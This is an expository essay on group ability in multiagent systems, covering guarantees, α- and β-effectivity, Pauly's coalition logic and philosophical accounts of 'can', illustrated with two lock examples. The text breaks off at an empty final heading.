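# Agency and ability in multiagent systems: what it means for a group to be able to bring about an outcome

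## What are we asking when we ask whether a group can do something?

The study of agency and ability in multiagent systems is about what several agents can bring about, separately or together, when the result depends on what all of them do. The subject belongs to logic, game theory and the philosophy of action. In this literature, an agent is anything we can model as choosing among options, whether a person, an organisation or a machine. A multiagent system is a situation with more than one agent.

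The study of group ability starts from everyday claims about what people can do together. In *Joint Abilities*, Albertzart (2025) gives the example of two friends who say that they can carry a table across the room, though one of them could not do it alone. She also gives larger examples from public debate, such as the claim that people together can mitigate climate change or relieve world poverty. In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) imagines four furniture movers who drop a piano in a stairwell and trap a child. The piano is too heavy for any one of them to lift, but one could truthfully say, "Together we can lift this."

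Other claims are about what a group could have done. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, discusses a case from Virginia Held (1970) in which a bully beats a defenceless person in a subway car while a few strangers look on. In Schmid's version, the bully is too strong for any single passenger, but two passengers could stop the beating together with minimal organisation. If nobody intervenes, it is natural to say afterwards that they could have stopped it.

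That sentence has at least four readings. It may mean only that an end to the beating was *possible*, because at least one of the ways the people present might have acted would have ended it. It may mean that the passengers could *guarantee* an end to it, because they had a course of action that would have worked whatever anyone else did. It may also mean that the passengers *knew how* to stop it, or that they *would have succeeded* if they had tried. One reading can be true when another is false, so an argument about what a group could have done easily goes wrong when the two sides have different readings in mind.

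(One further reading is easy to set aside. "You and I can crochet" normally means that you can and I can. Albertzart treats this as an ability that two people share, in the sense of having it in common, and not as one that they have together.)

### Two locks

Two examples illustrate the differences. In the two-of-three lock, Ada, Ben and Cleo each hold a key, and the lock opens if at least two of them turn their keys. In the matching-dial lock, Dora and Emil each set a dial to left or right, and the lock opens only if the two settings match.

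Each of these people has two *actions* to choose from. Anyone with a key can turn it or wait, and anyone with a dial can set it left or right. The possible *outcomes* are that the lock is open and that it is shut. A *coalition* is any set of agents. Unlike the members of a political coalition, they need not have organised themselves or even met. Ada alone is a coalition, as are Ada and Cleo together and all three keyholders. For completeness, logicians also count the empty set. A *joint action* consists of one action for each member of a coalition. "Ada turns and Cleo waits" is a joint action of Ada and Cleo.

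A *game form* lists the agents, the actions available to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, defines it as a game with all information about what the players want removed. The definition leaves out this information because a voting procedure or a constitution stays the same whoever is voting, and one can ask what power it gives people before asking what they will do with it.

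The models also assume that the players choose independently and concurrently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), this means that their choices do not influence one another, and nobody knows the others' choices when making their own. Ada, Ben and Cleo may agree on a plan beforehand, but they can't wait to see what the others choose before deciding.

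With two actions each, the three keyholders can produce eight combinations, and four of them open the lock.

| Ada | Ben | Cleo | Two-of-three lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| turns | turns | turns | open |
| turns | turns | waits | open |
| turns | waits | turns | open |
| turns | waits | waits | shut |
| waits | turns | turns | open |
| waits | turns | waits | shut |
| waits | waits | turns | shut |
| waits | waits | waits | shut |

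Dora and Emil can produce four combinations, of which two open theirs.

| Dora | Emil | Matching-dial lock |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | open |
| left | right | shut |
| right | left | shut |
| right | right | open |

Both structures also occur outside locks. The two-of-three lock works like a majority vote in a committee of three. It also resembles the subway case, most closely in the version in the slides *Plural Self-Knowledge Among Strangers*, where there are exactly three fellow passengers and at least two must cooperate. The matching-dial lock is matching pennies, a standard game in which two players each show heads or tails, but without the prizes.

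### What each person and each pair can force

In both locks exactly half of the combinations lead to "open", so counting combinations is no help in finding out who can do what. Miller describes a better way to read such a table. Pick a coalition, give each of its joint actions a row, and give each combination of actions by everybody else a column. For Ada and Ben, with Cleo on the outside, the eight combinations fall into this arrangement:

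| Ada and Ben | Cleo turns | Cleo waits |
|---|---|---|
| both turn | open | open |
| only Ada turns | open | shut |
| only Ben turns | open | shut |
| neither turns | shut | shut |

Every entry in the top row is "open", so Ada and Ben can force the lock open by both turning their keys, whatever Cleo does. The bottom row shows that they can also force it to stay shut if neither turns a key. In the two middle rows, where only one of them turns a key, the outcome depends on Cleo. The three keys work the same way, so Ada and Cleo can also force either outcome, and so can Ben and Cleo.

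Ada alone has no such row. If she turns, the lock stays shut when Ben and Cleo both wait, and if she waits, it opens when they both turn. She therefore cannot force either outcome, and neither Ben nor Cleo can do so alone. All three together can produce either outcome.

In the matching-dial lock, neither Dora nor Emil alone can force it to open or to stay shut, because whatever setting one chooses, the other's setting determines whether it opens. Together, they can force either outcome.

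What the search for a uniform row tests is the central notion of the formal literature. A coalition can *guarantee* a result if some joint action of its members works against every response by the agents outside it. The usual notation is ⟨C⟩φ, where C stands for the coalition and φ for a statement about the outcome. So ⟨Ada, Ben⟩open is true, ⟨Ada⟩open is false, and ⟨Ada⟩shut is false as well. (The laws that such statements obey, which make up the logic of guarantees, are a separate matter.)

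The order of "some" and "every" in the definition matters a lot. For every setting that Emil might choose, Dora has some setting that opens the lock, namely the same one. But this gives Dora no guarantee, because Dora would have to see Emil's dial before choosing. A guarantee requires a single action that works whatever the others do.

A coalition's inability to guarantee a result also does not imply that the people outside it can prevent that result. Both are true of the two-of-three lock, where Ada cannot force the lock open and Ben and Cleo can keep it shut. But Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, uses matching pennies to show that the inference fails in general, and the dials show this too. Dora cannot guarantee that the lock opens, and Emil cannot guarantee that it stays shut, because neither of them controls the outcome alone.

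It also helps to ask whether someone can prevent an outcome before calling them powerless. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, sorts coalitions by whether they can force a result, its opposite, both or neither. A coalition that can force both has "full control", as each pair has over its lock. A coalition that can force neither has "full inability", as every individual does in the two examples. Cases where a coalition can force only one of the two are common. Suppose that lifting Lawford-Smith's piano takes all four movers. No single mover can ensure that it goes up, but each can keep it down by refusing to lift. If the company has eight movers and any four suffice, a single mover can't keep it down either, so saying only that he can't lift the piano misses the difference between the two companies.

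### Why the four readings come apart

The locks can now do some work on the readings of "they could have stopped it".

Possibility is the weakest of them. A result is possible if it appears anywhere in the table, regardless of any coalition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds it plausible that an agent has the ability to do something only if it is possible for the agent to do it, but not that possibility is enough. For example, an open lock is possible, and Ada turning a key may well be part of how it opens, but Ben and Cleo can prevent her turning it from having any effect. Possibility and guarantee are equivalent only when the coalition includes everyone, since then nobody is left outside to respond. Claims about what "humanity" or "all of us" can do therefore need care, because under the guarantee reading they require only that some combination of everybody's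 actions would produce the result.

The tables leave out what the agents know. EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with a single agent. Ann is blind and stands at a light switch, which she can toggle or leave alone. Toggling turns the light on if it is off, and leaving the switch alone keeps it on if it is already on. Ann therefore knows that one of her two actions guarantees light, but she does not know which. The same can happen to a pair. Suppose the matching-dial lock also comes in a model that opens only when the settings differ, and that the two models look identical. Faced with one of these locks, Dora and Emil can be certain that some joint action of theirs will open it without knowing whether to match their settings.

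The remaining reading concerns what would happen if the group tried. This is an old and attractive account of ability for individuals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. The account has well-known problems even for individuals, and applying it to groups also requires saying what it means for a group to try. The natural suggestion is that a group tries when every member tries, which leads to quite different results for the two locks.

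Suppose Ada and Ben are in separate rooms and both want their lock open. The only sensible thing for each of them to do is turn the key, and when they do, the lock opens. Dora and Emil are also in separate rooms and want their lock open, but theirs opens only if they both set their dials to the left or both to the right. They know this but can't talk to each other. Neither has a reason to prefer left or right, and if each tosses a coin, they will fail half the time. So a pair can have joint actions that guarantee a result, know what those actions are, and try to achieve the result, but still fail. If Dora's and Emil's dials do match, that is luck. Albertzart makes the general point that a group's achieving a result does not prove that it had the ability to achieve it.

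An agent can also lack a guarantee of success even though she would succeed if she tried. Suppose Ben turns his key every morning out of habit. On an ordinary morning, Ada would open the lock if she tried. Still, ⟨Ada⟩open is false, because Ben is free to stay in bed.

Sometimes some or all of a group's members do not try. *Collective Agency and Coalitional Power in Games* (2025) discusses the oil producers' alliance OPEC+ in 2020, when demand had collapsed and its members were negotiating production cuts. In the article's simplified model, with American output low, Saudi Arabia and Russia each get a payoff of 4 if both cut and 2 if both overproduce, but each is tempted to overproduce while the other cuts. Russia refused to cooperate fully, a price war with Saudi Arabia followed, and prices fell to historic lows. The two countries could have jointly guaranteed lower combined output, though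 not a higher price, since the United States was outside the agreement. The article objects that the logic of guarantees takes the means of cooperation for granted. That seems fair as a description, since ⟨C⟩φ states what the members' actions would secure if they took them, not whether they will take them.

Formal work nonetheless tends to begin with the guarantee, with good reason, since one can check it from a table without knowing what anyone thinks or wants. Knowledge and willingness then come in as further conditions, and people disagree about how many of them "can" requires.

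### Where the question arises

Philosophers of action ask what an ability is, and whether several people can have one in the same sense as a single person. In voting theory, the question is what the rules allow a group to do. Under the Treaty of Rome, which set up the European Economic Community, a proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes in the Council. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no country alone could rule out either outcome. Even if France voted no, the others still had 13 votes. France and Germany together could block a proposal, because the other countries had only nine votes, but their own eight votes were not enough to pass one.

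Computer scientists face this question when they design systems with many interacting parts and need to know what some parts can ensure whatever the other parts do. Often they care more about what a part cannot do. Wang, in *A Logic of Inability*, gives the example of a containment mechanism, which is trustworthy only if the system inside cannot bypass it.

The question also matters for blame and duty. Most moral philosophers accept some version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. No passenger in the subway car could subdue the bully alone, so it seems that no passenger had a duty to. Schmid thinks people would still blame each passenger who took no initiative to gather the others, and that they would also want to say that the passengers together failed to act. Whether that second criticism can apply to three strangers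 who never spoke to one another depends on what it takes for them to have been able to act together.

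## Why is being able to do something more than its being possible?

Any account of what the subway passengers could have done together needs an account of what one person can do. The simplest account is that "can" means "possible". On this view, "Jones can speak German" means that it is possible for Jones to make himself understood in German. The example comes from a 1951 book by the logician G. H. von Wright.

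Plain possibility counts too many things as abilities, so the view restricts it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard illustration in 1976, which Mandelkern (2024) quotes in *Week 1*, a seminar handout. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis can, in the sense that his larynx and nervous system allow it. But he has never learned the language, and once we count his lack of training among the facts, he can't speak it either. "Can" therefore means "compatible with certain facts", and the context of the conversation determines which ones.

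Logicians describe what someone can do in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A world is *accessible* if it agrees with the actual world on the facts we are holding fixed. Someone can do a thing if and only if they do it in at least one accessible world.

The possibility view is attractive. As Schwarz (2020) points out in *Ability and possibility*, it gives one meaning to the "can" in "hydrangeas can grow here", "steel can withstand 1000 °C" and "Charley can play the piano". It also helps explain the distinction that the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities draws between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player at the service line with a ball and racket has the *specific* ability to serve, since she has everything she needs to do it. An equally good player who is miles from any court and has no racket has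 only the *general* ability. On the possibility view, the difference depends on whether we hold the missing racket fixed when we ask what is possible.

The guarantees in the lock examples are specific to the agent's situation. If Ada has left her key at home, "turn" is not among her actions in the game form, however good she is at turning keys.

### Lucky throws and red cards

In the mid-1970s, Anthony Kenny argued that this view fails whichever facts are held fixed, because some laws of possibility do not hold for ability.

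One law of possibility is that whatever happens is possible. The actual world agrees with itself on every fact, so it is always accessible. If ability is a kind of possibility, it follows that people can do whatever they in fact do. Kenny's counterexample is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime. Kenny also uses his own spelling as an example. He is never sure how to spell "seize", so he guesses, and half the time he spells it correctly without being able to spell it.

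These are cases of general ability, and Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, allows that there may be another ordinary sense in which people can do whatever they do. But the problem also seems to arise for a single throw. Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, notes that if success entailed ability, it would be a truism that Maria is able to hit the target on this throw if she is about to hit it by luck. It doesn't sound like one. But "Susie is unable to hit the dartboard on this throw, but she will" sounds like a contradiction. Santorio's explanation is that when we talk about ability, we take for granted that if the person does succeed, something about them is enough to produce the success. When that is false, neither "able" nor "unable" is appropriate. So a fluke doesn't prove ability, but Kenny's description of the lucky player as *unable* is more contentious.

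Kenny's other objection concerns "or". If it is possible that A or B happens, then A or B happens in some accessible world, so at least one of them is possible by itself. Ability seems to work differently. Given a pack of cards face down, you can pick out a card that is red or black, because any card will do, but you can't pick out a red one on request, or a black one.

This objection is more damaging. Some modal logics do without the law that whatever happens is possible, but the law about "or" is provable even in the weakest standard one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Jaster thinks darts make a better example than cards, because one can divide the board as finely as one likes. A player may be able to hit the board, and so one square millimetre of it or another, without being able to hit any particular square millimetre.

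### Some option, every result

In response, Mark Brown's *On the logic of ability* (1988) keeps possible worlds but groups them into sets. Each set contains the worlds that might result from one of the agent's options. The agent can bring about φ if and only if there is an option all of whose results satisfy φ. The possibility view requires only that φ hold in some world.

Clem, a darts player in Santorio's paper, reliably hits the board but cannot control which part she hits. Suppose she has two options.

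| Clem's option | Possible results |
|---|---|
| throw | dart in the upper half; dart in the lower half |
| keep the dart | no hit |

If Clem throws, the dart always lands in the upper or lower half, so she can bring about "upper or lower". But neither of her options guarantees an upper-half hit, and neither guarantees a lower-half hit, so she can't bring about either one. The argument about "or" relied on a single world, where the dart has to land in one half or the other. In a set of worlds, "upper or lower" can be true in every world even though the dart lands in the upper half in some and the lower half in others.

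The same table shows that success does not imply ability. Suppose Clem throws and the dart lands in the upper half. Her throw could also have landed in the lower half, so she had no option that ensured the upper half and was therefore not able to hit it, even though she did.

In Kenny's card example, if the pack is already lying on the table, the colour of the top card is settled, and drawing it has only one possible result. If that card is red, Brown's definition implies that you can draw a red card, contrary to Kenny's verdict. Unlike Clem, who lacks control over her dart, you lack information about which card is on top. To get Kenny's verdict, we have to either count as a result whatever might follow *for all you know*, or imagine a machine that shuffles the pack as you draw.

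The definition of ⟨C⟩φ follows Brown's pattern, with a coalition's joint actions in place of the agent's options and results that vary with what everyone else does. Kenny's two points also apply to it. If Ada and Ben both happen to turn their keys, the lock opens, but ⟨Ada⟩open is still false. Dora can guarantee that her lock ends up open or shut, since it has to be one or the other, but she cannot guarantee either outcome.

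The definition has odd consequences as a theory of the English word "can". Kenny thought that the President of the United States could bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but not that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed. On Brown's account, anyone who has an option can bring about the second, because it is true whatever happens. Mandelkern finds Kenny's point persuasive for "can bring it about that" but is less sure that it applies to "can" alone.

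Brown's meaning of "can" also gives the wrong result for "cannot but". Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) observe in *Agentive Modals* that "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that she is compelled to eat one. With Brown's "can", it would mean only that none of her options rules out her eating one. Dora then "cannot but" open her lock, since she has no way to make sure it stays shut, and that is plainly wrong. I take this as a reason for care in translating ⟨C⟩φ, and especially its negation, into English.

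### What would happen if she tried?

The main rival to the possibility view is the conditional analysis, which G. E. Moore defended in 1912. On this analysis, "can" means "would succeed if they tried". It distinguishes cases that the possibility view treats alike. Susie, a small child in Mandelkern and colleagues' paper, hardly ever hits a dartboard. She is also very unlikely to say "The world is everything that is the case". But she would succeed if she tried to say it, and we can't say the same about hitting the bull's-eye. The analysis can also handle "or". On Lewis's theory of conditionals, "if Clem threw, she would hit the upper or the lower half" can be true when neither "if Clem threw, she would hit the upper half" nor "if Clem threw, she would hit the lower half" is true.

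The standard counterexample to the view that being able to do something means that you would do it if you chose or tried to is Keith Lehrer's, from 1968. Someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, is offered a bowl of them. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so he is unable to take one. J. L. Austin's golfer is a case where the person has the ability but the conditional is false. She misses an easy putt that she was able to make. She did try, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried. A defender of the view can reply that she had the general ability and lacked the specific one on that occasion, but this reply doesn't address Lehrer's example.

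Mandelkern and colleagues repair the analysis by putting "some action" in front of the conditional. On their account, you can do A if there is a "practically available" action B such that, if you tried to do B, you would do A. Taking a sweet is not practically available to the man with the aversion. In their version of the golf case, a freak gust blows the ball off course, but the golfer would have made the shot by aiming to the right of a certain tree, so there was an action that would have worked.

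Which actions count as available to an agent depends partly on knowledge. In one example from the literature, Lizzie is on a plane that is falling fast, facing a hundred buttons. One turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot. If Lizzie answers "I can!" with no idea which button it is, they will rightly blame her. But a bystander who knows that it is the seventh button could truly say that she can do it, since she only has to press that one.

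The weak spot is "practically available", because it already sounds like a kind of ability. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, object that the best recent conditional accounts take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. The same is true of game forms, since "turn" and "wait" are on Ada's list before the analysis begins. This is harmless if the aim is to work out what people can achieve with the actions they have, but it means that ⟨C⟩φ cannot explain what it is for Ada to be able to turn a key.

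Schwarz defends the possibility view by arguing that sentences about ability have two readings. Maisy stands in front of a safe whose combination is 448-961-5237, but she doesn't know this. Can she open it? In a weaker sense she can, because she can dial those digits, and dialling them opens the safe. Schwarz calls this an *effective* ability. In a stronger sense she can't, because no decision she could make would give her good reason to believe that she was about to open it. That would take a *transparent* ability. (A false belief that one is unable doesn't destroy transparent ability. Dotty wrongly thinks that the only door of her room is locked, but she can still open it, because she knows what she would have to do if it were unlocked.)

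The stronger reading matters for what people ought to do. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, we would not blame Maisy for failing to open it. Advising her to open it would be useless, but telling her to dial 448-961-5237 would be excellent advice.

Schwarz can use this distinction to answer Kenny without Brown's second quantifier. There are accessible worlds where you draw a red-or-black card transparently, but none where you draw a red card transparently, so the stronger "can" does not distribute over "or". Ability may therefore still be a kind of possibility despite Kenny's examples, with the extra requirement built into what counts as doing the thing. A drawback is that transparent ability need not involve skill. If a time traveller reliably informs Betsy, a novice, that her next dart will hit the bull's-eye if she throws it, Schwarz accepts that she can hit it.

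A guarantee is closer to the weaker reading. Maisy, like Ann at her light switch, has a guarantee she doesn't know how to use. Whether a group needs the corresponding knowledge is a separate question.

### Does a good darts player guarantee anything?

An obvious objection to Brown's definition is that it is too strict. Suppose Ava hits the bull's-eye nine times out of ten. Any of her throws could miss, so she has no option that ensures a hit, and the definition groups her with a beginner who hits it once in a thousand throws. Yet Ava can hit the bull's-eye if anyone can. Storrs-Fox (2023) makes the general point in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* that abilities are often not surefire, and some are more fallible than others.

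Jaster's "success view" incorporates this. On a simplified version of it, you have an ability if you succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations where you intend to. Nine in ten may be enough, but one in a thousand is not. The view also leads to Kenny's conclusions in both of his cases. A single lucky hit doesn't make the proportion high. If Clem hits the board with 96 of 100 darts, 48 in each half, then with a threshold of 80 per cent she is able to hit the board but not able to hit either half on request.

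Much then depends on which situations are relevant. Schwarz points out that "Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in under 10 seconds" was true even though Bolt would have failed in most of the situations he was ever in, such as just after waking up or on an aeroplane. One can reply that only races in good conditions are relevant, but then the verdict depends as much on the choice of situations as on the proportion of successes. Storrs-Fox adds that we still lack an adequate account of what fallibility is, though it is natural to measure it by the share of attempts that fail.

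Abilities defined by a threshold probability of success also may not combine. Suppose Ada's and Ben's keys are stiff, and each succeeds in turning their own key nine times in ten, independently of the other. Both keys then turn only 81 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 90 per cent, Ada and Ben can each turn their own key, but together they can't turn both. Guarantees do combine, because if Ada can ensure that her key turns and Ben can ensure that his does, then together they can ensure that both do.

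The alternative is to keep "every result" but narrow which results count. In Santorio's causal model of an expert's throw, the dart hits the target if the thrower makes the correct movement and the background circumstances are favourable, with no sudden gusts and nobody pushing her. The expert makes the correct movement whenever she intends to throw, so in favourable circumstances her intention is enough for a hit. A novice's intention is not enough, because her movement depends partly on chance.

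We could abuse this restriction by discarding every circumstance in which a throw misses, which would give the hopeless player a guarantee too. So we have to decide what counts as favourable before we look at where the dart lands. The restriction also deals with only some of Ava's misses. It excludes those caused by a gust of wind, but she will sometimes miss on a calm day because of her own throw. Mandelkern and colleagues use both devices in their account of general ability. You have a general ability if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, some available action would succeed if you tried it.

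With several agents, we can set aside only some possibilities as abnormal. We can reasonably say that the four movers can lift the piano even though one of them might slip. But if we set aside the mornings when Ben stays in bed, we have already assumed his help in what Ada can "guarantee". When we say what someone can guarantee, we can assume ordinary physical conditions and still leave open what the other people will choose.

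## What can a coalition guarantee whatever the others do?

Once we specify the actions available to each person, we can work out what each coalition can force whatever the others do. Game theorists record this in an *effectivity function*, which shows, for each coalition and each set of outcomes, whether the coalition can force the outcome to fall within that set. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, used these functions to describe the blocking power of groups in a voting committee.

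The two-of-three lock has only two outcomes, open and shut, so the whole function fits in a small table. Every coalition can force the outcome into {open, shut}, because that set contains all the possibilities. Some outcome must occur, so no coalition can force it into the empty set.

| Coalition | Sets it can force the outcome into |
|---|---|
| the empty coalition | {open, shut} |
| Ada, Ben or Cleo alone | {open, shut} |
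| any two of them | {open}, {shut}, {open, shut} |
| all three | {open}, {shut}, {open, shut} |

With more outcomes, a coalition can have partial power. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini (2013), in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, work through a game in which two people each choose between Bach and Stravinsky. Suppose these are concerts, so the pair can meet at Bach, meet at Stravinsky or miss each other. By going to Bach, either person forces the outcome into {meet at Bach, miss each other}. Each can therefore rule out one of the two meetings, but it takes both of them to make a meeting happen. In general, a coalition that can force the outcome into a set can rule out everything outside it, but may be unable to control which outcome in the set occurs.

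An effectivity function leaves out *how* a coalition forces an outcome. The matching-dial lock and the similar-looking model that opens only when the settings differ have the same effectivity function. In both, Dora and Emil can each force only {open, shut}, and together they can force either result. The function doesn't show whether they should match their settings to open the lock.

### If Dora could see Emil's dial

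Another name for a guarantee is *α-effectivity*. Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, contrasts it with a weaker power, *β-effectivity*. With C for the coalition and X for a set of outcomes, the definitions differ only in the order of "some" and "every":

- α-effective: for *some* joint action of C and *every* joint action of the others, the outcome is in X.
- β-effective: for *every* joint action of the others there is *some* joint action of C that puts the outcome in X.

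Dora can't guarantee either outcome, but she has an answer to each of Emil's settings, so she is β-effective for both an open lock and a shut one. One can think of β-effectivity as what a coalition could force if it moved last and had seen what everyone else did. Ada is not β-effective for opening the two-of-three lock, because she can't open it if Ben and Cleo have both left their keys alone, even if she moves last.

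β-effectivity has a drawback as an account of what people can do, which is that such powers can conflict. Dora is β-effective for "open" and Emil is β-effective for "shut", and they are standing at the same lock. They can't both have the last move. α-effectivity never conflicts in this way. If Dora had a setting that guaranteed "open" and Emil had one that guaranteed "shut", they could use both at once, and the lock would have to be open and shut.

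Dora can answer each of Emil's settings with one that opens the lock if and only if Emil has no setting that keeps it shut whatever she does. In general, a coalition is β-effective for a result exactly when the agents outside it are not α-effective for the opposite result.

### Pauly's coalition logic

Marc Pauly based coalition logic on α-effectivity. He proposed it in a 1999 conference paper, *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, and developed it in his 2001 dissertation and a 2002 article, *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*. Most later work on the powers of groups starts from this logic.

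Its language has simple statements, such as "the lock is open", which we can combine with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". It also has a formula ⟨C⟩φ for every coalition C and every formula φ. The dissertation and the article use square brackets instead. Since φ can be any formula, it can itself contain a guarantee. For instance, ⟨Ada⟩⟨Ben⟩open means that Ada can act now to ensure that Ben will then be able to open the lock.

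Pauly interprets such formulas in models with many states. Each state has its own game form, whose outcomes are also states. The formula ⟨C⟩φ is true at a state if and only if C is α-effective there for the set of states where φ is true. Each ⟨C⟩ therefore describes what C can guarantee in one step. Describing strategies that extend over an unlimited number of steps requires a richer language.

Pauly's logic has five axioms besides the laws of propositional logic. In the table, N is the coalition of all agents, ∅ is the empty coalition, ⊤ is a trivially true statement and ⊥ is a contradiction.

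| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | ¬⟨C⟩⊥ | No coalition can ensure a contradiction. |
| Safety | ⟨C⟩⊤ | Every coalition can ensure what is true in any case. |
| Monotonicity | ⟨C⟩(φ ∧ ψ) → ⟨C⟩φ | A coalition that can ensure two things at once can ensure either of them. |
| N-maximality | ¬⟨∅⟩¬φ → ⟨N⟩φ | If φ is not bound to be false, all agents together can ensure it. |
| Superadditivity | (⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨D⟩ψ) → ⟨C ∪ D⟩(φ ∧ ψ), where C and D have no common member | Coalitions without common members can combine their guarantees. |

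The logic also has two rules of inference, modus ponens and a rule that lets us replace the formula after ⟨C⟩ with a logically equivalent one.

Liveness holds because every combination of actions has an outcome, and safety holds because every agent always has at least one action. The empty coalition has nothing to choose, so ⟨∅⟩φ means that φ will be true whatever anybody does. N-maximality holds because, if ⟨∅⟩¬φ is false, at least one combination of actions leads to φ, and the agents together can choose that combination. They might still fail to coordinate on it. Superadditivity governs how the powers of separate coalitions combine. The coalitions can't share members, because a shared member might have to do two different things at once.

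These laws imply others. For example, if a coalition C can ensure φ, the agents outside C cannot ensure not-φ, a property Pauly calls *regularity*. If they could, then by superadditivity all agents together could ensure "φ and not-φ", which liveness rules out.

Pauly proved that the axioms are sound and complete, which means we can derive a formula from them if and only if it is true at every state of every model of this kind. Someone who rejects a law of coalition logic must therefore reject something in the models.

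In this logic, reasoning about groups also appears to be harder than reasoning about individuals. Deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Pauly attributes this to agents' ability to combine their strategies. Without that ability, the problem would be NP-complete, which computer scientists generally believe to be easier. Checking whether a formula is true in a given finite model takes much less time, proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula.

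Monotonicity seems so obvious that one can easily forget to list it. Wang's axioms in *A Logic of Inability* include the other four and both rules, but not monotonicity, and it does not follow from them. To see why, suppose that Dora and Emil operate a signal that can show red, amber or green, and that somebody draws up this list of their powers:

| Coalition | Sets it can supposedly force the outcome into |
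|---|---|
| the empty coalition | {red, amber, green} |
| Dora | {red}, {red, amber, green} |
| Emil | {red, amber, green} |
| Dora and Emil | every set except the empty one |

The list satisfies liveness, safety, N-maximality and superadditivity. But on this list, Dora can ensure that the signal is red and cannot ensure that it is red or amber, even though ensuring the first also ensures the second. Only monotonicity rules the list out. The omission of monotonicity is easy to repair, and it doesn't undermine what Wang shows about the structure of inability, because Wang argues directly from the game models.

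### Guarantees that a coalition cannot use together

A coalition may be able to guarantee φ and able to guarantee "if φ then ψ" without being able to guarantee ψ. In the usual logics of necessity, by contrast, ψ is necessary whenever φ and "if φ then ψ" are both necessary.

Suppose the outcome of the two-of-three lock includes a record of who turned a key. Ada and Ben can ensure that the lock opens by both turning their keys. They can also ensure that *if* the lock opens, Cleo has turned her key. If they both leave their keys alone, the lock stays shut and the conditional is trivially true. But they can't ensure that Cleo turns her key. As Wang explains, the joint action that secures the conditional need not be the one that secures its first half. Ada and Ben can't both turn their keys and leave them alone, so they can't use the two guarantees together.

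For the same reason, a coalition that can ensure φ and can ensure ψ may not be able to ensure both. Ada and Ben can open the lock or keep it shut, but not both at once. Similarly, a critic who shows that a committee could have secured each of ten good results individually has not shown that it could have secured any two of them together.

The inference does work when the conditional is inevitable. If an alarm rings whenever the lock opens, and nobody can disconnect it, then Ada and Ben can make the alarm ring by opening the lock. In symbols, ⟨∅⟩(φ → ψ) and ⟨C⟩φ imply ⟨C⟩ψ. The empty coalition shares no members with C, so by superadditivity C can guarantee φ ∧ (φ → ψ). This conjunction entails ψ, so by monotonicity C can guarantee ψ.

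### From a list of powers back to a game

So far we have started from a game form and worked out who can force what. Someone designing a constitution might instead decide first what each group should be able to force, and then look for a procedure that gives the groups exactly those powers.

Pauly's *representation theorem* was meant to settle when such a procedure exists. Each of the five axioms corresponds to a condition on effectivity functions. Monotonicity, for example, becomes the condition that if a coalition can force the outcome into a set, it can also force it into any superset. An effectivity function that meets all five conditions is called *playable*. According to the theorem, the playable functions are exactly the effectivity functions of game forms.

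It is easy to check that every game form has a playable function. To prove the other direction, Pauly constructs a game form from a list of powers. For every coalition they might belong to, each player names one of the sets of outcomes that the coalition is supposed to be able to force. The rules then divide the players into groups whose members have named the same set for their group, and the outcome has to lie in all of these sets. Superadditivity and liveness ensure that the sets have at least one outcome in common. Each player also names a number, and if the sets have several outcomes in common, the sum of the numbers determines which player picks one of them.

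Goranko and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The proof assumes that if a coalition can force a set, its members can all name that set, but the empty coalition has no members to name it.

They also give a counterexample to the theorem, with one player and the natural numbers as possible outcomes. On the list of powers, the player can force the outcome into any infinite set but not into any finite one, and the empty coalition can force it into any set that omits only finitely many numbers. This list meets all five conditions, but no one-player game form could produce it, because each of the player's choices would lead to a particular number. If a choice leads to 7, for example, the player can force the outcome into the finite set {7}.

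To repair the theorem, Goranko and colleagues add a condition and call the functions that meet it *truly playable*. In one equivalent version, the condition is that whenever all agents together can force the outcome into a set, they can force some particular outcome in that set. The effectivity functions of game forms are exactly the truly playable ones. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) shows that the corrected theorem also follows from an older result of Peleg's.

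When there are finitely many outcomes, every playable function is truly playable, so the correction makes no difference to locks or committees. If the empty coalition can force the outcome into each of two sets, then by superadditivity it can force the outcome into their overlap. Because there are finitely many sets, repeating this step leads to the smallest set into which the empty coalition can force the outcome. This set contains exactly the outcomes that can occur, and by N-maximality all agents together can bring about any one of them. The counterexample has no smallest such set, because one can always leave out one more number.

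The correction also leaves coalition logic unchanged. Any formula that is true somewhere in a playable model is also true somewhere in a finite one, where the two kinds of function coincide. Pauly's axioms therefore remain complete, and no formula of his language can express the difference. Goranko and colleagues express it by adding an operator that means "there is a particular outcome that all agents together can enforce, and φ is true in it". Wang's *Beyond Ability* still states the original version of the theorem, though the error would matter only in a model with infinitely many outcomes.

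### What follows from being unable

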